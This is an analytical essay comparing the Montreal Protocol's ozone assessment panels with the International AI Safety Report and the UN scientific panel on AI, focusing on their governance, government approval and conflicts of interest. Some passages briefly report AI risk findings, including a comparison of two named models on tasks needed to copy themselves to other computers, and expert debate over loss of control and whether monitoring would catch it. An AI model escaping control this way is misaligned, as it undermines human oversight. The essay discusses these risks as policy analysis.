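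Few episodes show so clearly that an assessment changed a decision. But no negotiator had asked the Ozone Trends Panel a question, and the 1986 assessment also predated the treaty's panels. Both episodes support joint assessment without government approval. Only evidence from after 1987 can support the further claim that experts do best when they answer negotiators' questions.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the treaty's parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The first panels reported in 1989. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 developed countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

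### Three panels and the questions they answer

There were four panels at first. *Assessment Panels*, an archived history of these bodies, says the technology and economics panels merged shortly after the parties' 1990 meeting. That left the Scientific Assessment Panel, which covers the atmosphere; the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which covers the effects of extra ultraviolet light on people, crops and ecosystems; and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel), which covers what can replace the controlled chemicals and at what cost. Under the original terms of reference, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes, a working group of the parties consolidated the reports and drafted recommendations. The panels now combine the results themselves in a synthesis report, and the next one is due by 30 April 2027.

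The parties closely control appointments to the technology panel. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel should have 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries. Governments nominate the members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The panel has technical options committees of about 20 people each, which cover subjects such as foams and the pesticide methyl bromide. Each committee's co-chairs choose its members in consultation with the panel. Members of the panel and its committees may not represent a government in the talks while they serve, or take instructions from whoever nominated them.

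The experts work by consensus, and their reports must reflect any minority views. The panel passes a committee's report to the parties with its own comments but can make only agreed corrections to it. It offers recommendations only on request, does not recommend policy, and does not judge how well any country has carried out its plans. The terms do not provide for governments to approve the text. They also bar observers from meetings and restrict access to drafts, so outsiders can check much less of how the authors reached their conclusions than they can at the IPCC.

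Parties put questions to the panels through numbered decisions at their annual meetings. One question concerned HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas produced mainly as a by-product of making another refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than countries report. The parties raised the matter in decision XXXV/7, and the Ozone Secretariat lists responses from both the science and technology panels. The two panels gave the parties an update in Kigali in November 2026. The discrepancy remained, so the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data and asked the science panel for further analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported. When the ozone panels leave a question partly answered, they can expect the same delegates to follow up, whereas an IPCC author may wait years for the next report.

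Panel members are also available to delegates during negotiations. IISD noted that at talks in 2025, experts from the technology panel and its committees supported delegates working on draft decisions. This contact makes the panels more salient and gives delegates many chances to learn what a technical sentence means without voting on its wording. The parties also ask the panels to report any significant development that deserves their attention, even if nobody has asked about it.

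The science panel's main assessment takes longer than these replies. According to the timetable from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, author teams for the 2026 edition formed in early 2025, and drafts went through two rounds of external review. Authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. In July they spent five days in Geneva reviewing their own executive summary. That is about as long as an IPCC approval session, but here the scientists were reviewing their own text. The 55-page summary is now out, and the full report is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Two of the four co-chairs work for NOAA and NASA, so American government scientists still help lead this assessment after the US withdrawal from the IPCC.

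### Why the technology panel recruits from industry

Atmospheric chemists can measure CFCs without help from manufacturers such as DuPont. But finding out whether an electronics factory can stop cleaning circuit boards with CFC solvents requires knowing how the factory solders them, what residue the solder leaves and how clean the customer needs the boards to be. In the 1980s most of the people who knew this worked for the factories. Some electronics firms found that they could clean boards with water or with a solvent made from citrus peel. Others changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, an option that companies selling CFCs had little reason to look for.

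The Rand and academy studies had also consulted industry, so consultation alone cannot explain why the technology panel did better. According to Parson, it did better because it brought engineers from many firms together to solve a common problem. A researcher surveying companies has no good way to check a claim that a substitute will not work, but an engineer who makes that claim on a committee may be sitting beside one whose firm already uses the substitute. The engineers' employers also benefited, because they learned early which substitutes worked and where a market was opening.

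The first technology panel concluded in 1989 that countries could feasibly cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, far more than the 25% or 50% in earlier studies. The comparison makes the panel look better than it should, because those studies were about a decade old and the 1987 treaty had since given every firm a reason to look for substitutes. The panel's members did not invent most of what they described, but they gave negotiators a judgement that companies could not easily dismiss as the work of outsiders.

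Industry experts may also favour whatever their employers sell. Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm the ozone layer, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes them as very powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties had to adopt the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. Since the early 1990s, environmental groups had promoted hydrocarbon refrigerants, which chemical companies could not patent. It is hard to say whether a panel with fewer industry members would have steered governments away from HFCs, because hydrocarbons are flammable and the parties had asked about ozone, not climate.

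The rules on conflicts of interest developed gradually. The parties adopted a code of conduct in 1996 and revised its disclosure rules in 2006, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*. They adopted fuller rules in 2012, after the technology panel had done its most influential work. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the parties called it essential to avoid "even the appearance of any conflict" and took note of the IPCC's new conflict-of-interest committee.

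Members must now declare their interests every year and report any changes within 30 days. These interests include jobs, shares, patents and funding for their work on the panel. The Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations. Marta Pizano, a panel co-chair, declared that she was an independent consultant who often worked for the agencies that carry out the Protocol's projects. A member may keep an interest confidential, for example to protect a trade secret, but must then stay out of all discussion of that subject. As at the IPCC, a strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest.

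A member with a conflict of interest can step back from part of the work and still answer colleagues' questions about it. If the member refuses, the Ozone Secretariat's rules require three quarters of the rest of the panel to vote for recusal, which on a panel of 20 means 15 of the other 19 members. Dismissing a member altogether takes only a two-thirds majority. The rules therefore rely mainly on disclosure and balance, on the assumption that nearly everyone who knows the subject has some stake in it and that members with opposed stakes will check one another.

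### Whether the assessments made the treaty work

The Protocol has worked. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the last full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to unusual weather and reports that recovery is still on track. A newer concern is that factories leak ozone-depleting chemicals they use as raw materials. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, according to research, these leaks and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

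It is harder to show that the assessments caused the success. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation in the 1987 talks, compared ozone with climate in *Contrasting approaches* (Benedick, 1999). He noted that frustration over the climate talks had led "some revisionists" to call the Montreal Protocol an easy victory with no lessons for climate policy. People who hold this view usually point to cheap substitutes, the small number of producers and US interests. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* also treats national interests and sovereignty as no less important than claims to knowledge.

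Cheap substitutes explain the speed of the later CFC phase-out better than they explain the signing of the Protocol in 1987. When governments signed, nobody could buy replacements for the main uses in large quantities, and companies expected them to be expensive. Many turned out to be cheap only after the treaty had forced firms to look for them, and the technology panel helped to spread what the firms found. Still, no assessment could have ended CFC production by 1996 if engineers had not found substitutes.

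The small number of producers also mattered, but it fits Parson's account quite well. Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so the Ozone Trends Panel only had to convince a few boards, and DuPont's change of position moved a large part of the market. Companies that could make the replacements also stood to profit if a ban applied to all their competitors. The same report would presumably have achieved far less in an industry with thousands of producers.

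The argument from American interests is stronger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that, by the US government's own cost-benefit analysis, the country would have gained from cuts even by acting alone, mainly because they would prevent skin cancers. That would explain why American negotiators pushed so hard. But the analysis relied on the scientific assessments for its estimate of global ozone loss, so interests and assessments were not separate causes. American interests also do not explain why other governments came to support the treaty. Trade restrictions on countries outside it helped persuade them, as did a fund, agreed in 1990, to pay developing countries' costs. Neither measure depended much on the form of the assessments.

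The panels have kept roughly the same form for decades, but governments do not always act on their advice. In July 2026 the technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28–1.75 billion for 2027–2029 (Refindustry, *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector*, 2026). The parties then gave the panel further guidance for a supplementary report (IISD, 2026). In November they settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The total was little more than half of the panel's lowest initial figure, even though negotiators had asked for the estimate themselves.

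The form of the assessments probably mattered most between 1988 and 1992, when governments moved from halving CFCs to phasing them out. Governments already had a treaty and a reason to act, but lacked a trustworthy answer about what was feasible. The 1987 agreement owed more to American pressure and to the joint scientific assessment, in which the treaty's panels had no part. This evidence comes from a single treaty, so nobody can say how well the same panels would have worked if substitutes had cost more.

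### What AI shares with ozone and what it lacks

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose an intergovernmental commission to build scientific consensus on advanced AI, and list the ozone treaty's science panel among its precedents. They expect two obstacles: the limited research on advanced AI and the politicization of the commission's work. The treaty's technology panel may be a closer precedent, because much of what governments want to know about AI concerns engineering, such as whether developers can make a model's safeguards hard to remove, what this would cost and how soon they could do it. Many of the people who can answer these questions work for companies, as did many of the experts on CFC substitutes.

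Like the CFC industry, AI also has only a few firms at the frontier, so an assessment that convinced them could have a large effect. A technical committee on AI could draw on firms with differing interests, such as the developers that sell the models and the banks, hospitals and security companies that use them. This would help only if the members knew enough to contradict one another. A hospital engineer can report how a model fails there but probably cannot check a developer's statement about an unreleased model.

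Ozone scientists had an independent check that AI researchers lack. CFCs and HFC-23 end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Scientists used such measurements to show that reported HFC-23 emissions were too low. Outsiders have no similar way to find out what an AI company has learned from its own tests. An AI panel would need access to unreleased models and internal results. Without that access, the panel would be in much the same position as Rand when it surveyed the chemical companies.

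AI also has no agreed quantity to limit. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, so governments could write a schedule in tonnes and ask the panels whether users could meet it. The most obvious candidate is the computing power used to train a model. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A limit that covered all dangerous models in one year could therefore miss many dangerous models a few years later. The harm also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model.

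The largest difference is that AI has no global treaty with controls like the Montreal Protocol's. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets no limits like those the ozone panels help governments review. The ozone panels were useful because the parties had to settle exemptions, deadlines and payments, and came back every year with new questions. A small group of governments could create some demand for such advice without a global agreement, for example by committing to write a common rule for testing models and asking a technical panel which tests work. The questions would then come from officials who had a decision to make, although other governments would have no say in them.

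## The case for a report controlled by its scientific chair: the International AI Safety Report

AI has no treaty whose parties could put questions to an expert panel, but governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. The International AI Safety Report is meant to give them a common account of the science before each summit. Governments nominate people to comment on drafts, but the final wording is up to the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

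The main argument for this arrangement is that governments have no veto. At an IPCC session, a delegate can withhold consent until the authors soften a sentence, even a sound one. An adviser with no veto has to persuade the scientists that the sentence is wrong, unclear or incomplete. The scientists still hear what governments know and what confuses their officials, but they have no reason to weaken an accurate statement to win consent. They can also describe disputes between experts without having to settle them before publication. A government that would prefer a late report cannot delay it by blocking the timetable.

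### From a summit promise to a yearly report

On 2 November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would have a narrow scope, summarise existing research rather than produce new findings, and make no policy recommendations. Britain commissioned Bengio and supplied the secretariat. The mandate did not create an organisation with member states, so governments had no assembly in which to approve or reject a text.

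The interim version, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, a week before a summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. At that point the final version was due by the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. This first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, with contributions from 96 experts.

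AI then advanced quickly enough that the writers issued two short updates before the next full report. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities in October 2025, and a November update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio described the October update as a bridge to the next full report (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The second full report, the latest so far, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi.

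The first full report took about 15 months from the mandate, and the second followed a year later. The IPCC's sixth assessment took eight years, but chair control explains only a small part of that difference, because approval sessions are short and IPCC authors cover a much larger literature. Chair control does prevent disputes like the one over the timetable of the IPCC's seventh assessment. The first full AI report missed its deadline by about four weeks, and its rules did not require governments to agree on a new date.

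### What the nominees can change

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first report. According to a UK government press release, the IPCC's practices helped inspire these rules, but the rules omit government approval. The chair has the final say on the scope, the members of the writing group and the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each participating government or international organisation, meets at least twice to comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

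A government cannot veto a statement, but it can object publicly in a footnote, alongside the evidence it disputes. At the IPCC, governments usually have the easier option of keeping the disputed sentence out of the text.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of just over 30 people for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the nominees then reviewed a combined draft, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". The nominees gave "technical feedback only", so a nominee could tell the writers that they had misread a study or missed research from her country, but could not make them delete an accurate finding because it embarrassed her government or a company at home.

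Many of the nominees are not really delegates. The July 2025 list of panel members in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* includes a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and France's national AI coordinator, but also professors from Brazil and China and the chief technology officer of Sony. Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) reports that Ireland's nominee, the deputy head of a state research agency, said he worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts. Comments from such people may give a ministry's position, their own view as scientists or their colleagues' advice. This probably improves the comments as science, but it also makes it harder to say that a government took part.

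Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can correct mistakes about their own systems that nobody else would notice, but they also have an interest in milder descriptions of the risks. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of that edition. It would be more accurate to say that neither controlled the content, since the writers considered comments from both and changed the text where they saw a need.

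Bengio and colleagues name the reviewers but, unlike the IPCC, do not publish each reviewer's comments. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much influence the reviewers had, or whether the writers favoured comments from their own countries, as Crippa and Bayer suspect IPCC authors of doing. Publishing the comments would take little effort and would let other researchers look for such a pattern.

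The secretariat collates the nominees' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Most of its staff work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the rest work for Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. Britain has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries choose a permanent international home for it. The 2026 edition reproduces some of the AI Security Institute's test results, so the writers have to judge the findings of an organisation that employs most of the people managing the review.

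### Findings that governments might have cut

The 2026 edition includes material similar to what governments removed from the IPCC's mitigation summary in Berlin in 2014. One chart ranks countries by how many working-age people use AI, from over half in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer economies. Another compares two named models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on tasks an AI system would need to master to copy itself to other computers. The report also states that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove. China and France both have nominees on the panel and companies that release open-weight models.

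Nobody knows what an approval session would have done with these passages. The comparison with Berlin is also imperfect, because the cuts there affected only the summary, while the charts and model comparisons above come from the body of the AI Safety Report. The AI Safety Report's executive summary names no AI developer and mentions uneven adoption without ranking any country, so parts of it read like text that delegates could have approved. It also makes some blunt statements, for instance that developers have incentives to withhold important information and that the pace of development can lead them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Chair control has made a clearer difference to how the report treats disagreement.

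### How the writers handle evidence and disagreement

When delegates have to approve a text, any of them can easily object to a claim that experts dispute by citing the other side. The International AI Safety Report instead describes the disagreement. On loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, it reports that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. This shows officials what evidence might change the experts' minds, which a compromise sentence probably would not have done.

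The International AI Safety Report treats AI's effects on jobs in a similar way. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists also disagree about future effects, partly because some assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and others do not.

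However, a phrase like "some experts" can hide how widely a view is held. The report cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it is not, but it does not estimate how many experts hold either view, so readers cannot distinguish a fringe opinion from an even split. The 2026 edition partly addresses this for the pace of AI progress by adding forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress.

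The International AI Safety Report grades the strength of evidence in ordinary words. It calls the evidence on harms from AI-generated media "robust", and explains that the evidence on risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section also lists the main gaps in the evidence. But readers have to guess whether "early" evidence in one section is stronger than "emerging" evidence in another.

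An asterisk marks any source that an AI company published, or for which most of the authors have ties to one. For example, the report puts an asterisk on OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Few people outside OpenAI have the data to check that number, so it helps to know where it came from.

All of this depends on the chair being fair, and Bengio has strong views on AI risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026, as co-chair of the UN Panel, he said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His choice of colleagues offers some protection. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims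 about AI. The writers also show restraint where a sceptic would most expect bias, stating that the AI systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. But a chair can also influence readers through emphasis. The report gives eight pages to loss of control and five to the effects on jobs, and it is hard to say what the right proportion would be.

### Writing for summits

Each section of the 2026 edition starts with its main findings and ends with the challenges policymakers face, and a three-page executive summary covers the whole report. The British government also published the 2025 summary in Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian. The writers mostly inform decisions without recommending them. For example, they ask whether governments should have rules on what AI systems can access. They explain that keeping AI out of critical environments may reduce its benefits,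 while allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail, and they leave the choice to governments.

Publishing before a summit gets ministers' attention, but the governments that met in Delhi, unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, had no decision to make that depended on the experts' answer. The report's writers have the more general aim of helping officials with what they call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. This makes the report relevant to many governments, but perhaps not essential to any.

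The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It covers "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops subjects such as bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the UN Panel. The Bletchley mandate also specified a narrow scope, so the 2025 edition had arguably departed from it. The 2026 edition still keeps the sections on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

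The narrower scope probably makes the report more useful to officials who work on national security or the most advanced models. It is less useful to a government whose main concern is whether AI treats its minorities fairly. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in another foreword that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Nominees can argue for including such subjects, but under the 2024 rules the chair makes the final decision on scope.

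Most countries have no nominee to make that argument, because membership of the panel largely follows the guest list of the Bletchley summit. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries and three international organisations nominated someone. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them, and Russia was absent. The writing team is even less varied, since nearly all its members work at institutions in North America or Europe.

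### What it means for a government to back the report

The United States is the only country on the July 2025 list of nominees that is missing from the 2026 edition. *U.S. Withholds Support From Major International AI Safety Report* (TIME, February 2026) reports that, according to Bengio, the United States gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were avoiding international commitments. The United States had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Commerce Department did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

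TIME called the move largely symbolic, and it had little effect on the report's text. The United States had no veto, and the AI Safety Report came out before the Delhi summit as planned. The report also lost little American expertise, since its writers include researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most of the leading American developers reviewed the draft. But it no longer had the support of the government with the most authority over those developers. Bengio told TIME that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

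It is less clear what the other governments' backing involved. In practice, a government backs the report by nominating someone to comment on drafts and allowing itself to be listed. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, but a disclaimer in the report says that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development.

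Some governments do a little more. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page presents the findings and names the country's nominee and reviewers. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the report, and the nominees' role includes promoting the findings in their own countries.

This is much weaker than the ownership that defenders of IPCC approval describe. A minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the government never agreed to it. The American refusal made other governments' support slightly more meaningful, because it showed that a country can take its name off. But a ministry may leave its name on because nobody senior has read the draft, and outsiders can't tell that apart from deliberate support.

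Weak backing has one advantage, because governments that commit to nothing have little reason to fight over the wording. China and the United States both had nominees on the panel for the 2025 edition, but the two governments would probably have struggled to approve it line by line. Each government could strengthen its backing by publishing a short reply that states which findings it accepts, which it disputes and why. Ministers would then find it harder to ignore a finding that their own government had accepted in writing, and the chair would still decide what the report contained.

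## The case for a universal panel without government approval: the United Nations panel on AI

Most governments had no say in who wrote the AI Safety Report. All UN member states can vote on who writes the UN Panel's reports, but not on the text.

Governments vote on the authors before there is a report to edit, which gives them a stake in the panel but no way to soften its findings. In many countries, politicians similarly appoint judges but then have no say in their verdicts. A politician who helped choose the judges can't easily call the court illegitimate, and the public can trust a verdict more because no politician could order it.

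The UN can also offer this share to governments that other bodies leave out. According to UN figures cited in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), 118 countries have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. A health ministry in one of those countries has little reason to regard a report by North American and European scientists as its own, even if the report is sound. It has somewhat more reason to regard a report that way if its country's ambassador could vote on who wrote it and that vote counted as much as China's.

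The panel's credibility is supposed to come from its independence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains in its first report that its members are UN "experts on mission" and that each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, defended this separation at the launch on 1 July 2026, saying that truth and preferences are different kinds of object and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted" (quoted from the United Nations' automatic transcript). His example was the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The IPCC's history supports a milder claim, since governments there have mostly removed true statements rather than distorted them. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable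 in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

### What the resolution provides

The panel's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Under it, 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year, and can issue thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief in September.

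The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where the UN Panel presents its report and governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss policy. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with the UN Panel's first report to inform it, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes.

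Having a separate forum for policy should protect the science, as the Montreal Protocol does for the ozone panels. But unlike the Protocol's parties, delegates to the Dialogue have no controls to tighten or payments to settle, and no formal way to put a question to the UN Panel. An early paper from the negotiations would have let the Dialogue suggest subjects for assessment, but the final resolution does not. It lets the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but otherwise the Panel's members choose their own subjects. This keeps governments from steering the agenda, but probably makes the UN Panel less salient than the ozone panels.

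The resolution limits both the UN Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. The Panel's members can assess how criminals use AI to break into computer networks, for example, but not how armies use it to select targets. The exclusion presumably made agreement easier among governments that are developing AI weapons. It also leaves the evidence incomplete, because some AI models have both civilian and military uses.

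### Seven months of negotiation

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which began in January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. In February they set out their first ideas in the UN General Assembly's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They proposed a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee the nominations.

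Developing countries wanted something much closer to the IPCC. In March their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), speaking together with China, "strongly" rejected the selection committee. The bloc proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states, with independent scientists in working groups below them. It argued that this would balance political legitimacy and scientific credibility. It did not ask for line-by-line approval, though a plenary could presumably have claimed that power later.

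The drafts then moved closer to the bloc's position before moving away from it again. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describe the first two drafts, and the UN General Assembly published the later ones.

| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | What governments could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | Suggest subjects through the Dialogue |
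| Developing countries' proposal, 14 March | States elect the bureau, and a merit-based process selects the scientists | Sit as a plenary |
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Hear the findings at the Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | A 20-person committee appoints them, and governments elect half of the committee | Discuss the work twice a year in a "Plenary on AI" and give input |
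| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them | Give views at one Assembly session a year |
| Adopted text, 26 August | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them | Give views at up to two Assembly sessions a year |

Oweke gives the fullest account of the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He reports that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke is not neutral, because he represented the bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the think tank.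 In March the bloc demanded an elected bureau under a plenary, which was more than a tenuous link, although the phrase may fit its later position. The drafts support the outline of his account, since the plenary appeared in May and was gone by early June.

Both sides had interests as well as principles. Countries with few AI researchers could expect few seats on a panel chosen for expertise, while a plenary would have given each an equal voice. Richer countries mostly had their own experts to consult, so they lost less by giving up a formal role.

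Some of the final bargaining concerned how much say governments should have over who sits on the panel. The UN General Assembly's third revision, in late June, allowed a second yearly session with the co-chairs and required the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which earlier text had only requested. The fourth, issued on 17 July, dropped both the instruction that the Secretary-General give due consideration to governments' nominees and a limit of two members per nationality. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors, circulated this version under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case the next day. Some governments presumably objected, because both provisions are back in the adopted text.

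The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union's speaker said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake this for giving up their priorities.

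### Choosing the forty

The UN accepted applications for about five weeks in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Newsday reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regions. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The other 156 member states have no national on the UN Panel, so it can claim to represent them only if they accept experts from elsewhere.

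On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes the debate that followed, in which governments wanted different things from the 40 members. The European Union asked for scientific excellence and independence, China wanted the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted them to listen to developing countries.

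The United States objected on grounds of sovereignty. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

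The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, or even recommend that governments do so, which weakens the first part of this objection. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The FAQ lists the selection criteria, such as expertise and geographical balance, but does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40. Publishing an explanation would help, though it would not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should have no role in AI.

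American diplomats had also let the resolution on the UN Panel pass without a vote six months earlier, in August 2025. At the same meeting, they demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. They could have done the same with the UN Panel. The US government also withheld its support from the 2026 AI Safety Report, which does not depend on the UN's mandate, so a narrower UN role might not have secured American support for the panel. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on the UN Panel in a personal capacity, so the panel, like the AI Safety Report, has American expertise despite lacking the US government's support.

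Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of the experts, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative supported the creation of the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov. He said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without also withholding its support from the other 39.

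Ukraine's objection also shows that governments and commentators still tend to see the members as representing their countries, even though they serve "in a personal capacity". Fudan University, for example, writes in its warm assessment of the first report that the two Chinese members' participation reflects China's active engagement in UN governance of AI. This perception probably helps the UN Panel's legitimacy in countries that have a member, but it may hurt credibility among readers who distrust those countries' governments.

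### A first report in three months

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa. They had to finish a report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. In the three months after their first meeting, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual meetings. Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half, with figures through May. The report appeared on 1 July as a "preliminary" assessment and covers seven areas, from AI science and economics to democracy and child safety.

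The resolution does not require outside review, and the UN Panel's description of how it worked mentions none. The description defers wider consultation with outside experts to later briefs and annual reports. Forty specialists can check one another's work to some extent, but many work in quite different fields. For example, the only member able to spot a mistake in the passage on children's digital rights may be the specialist who drafted it.

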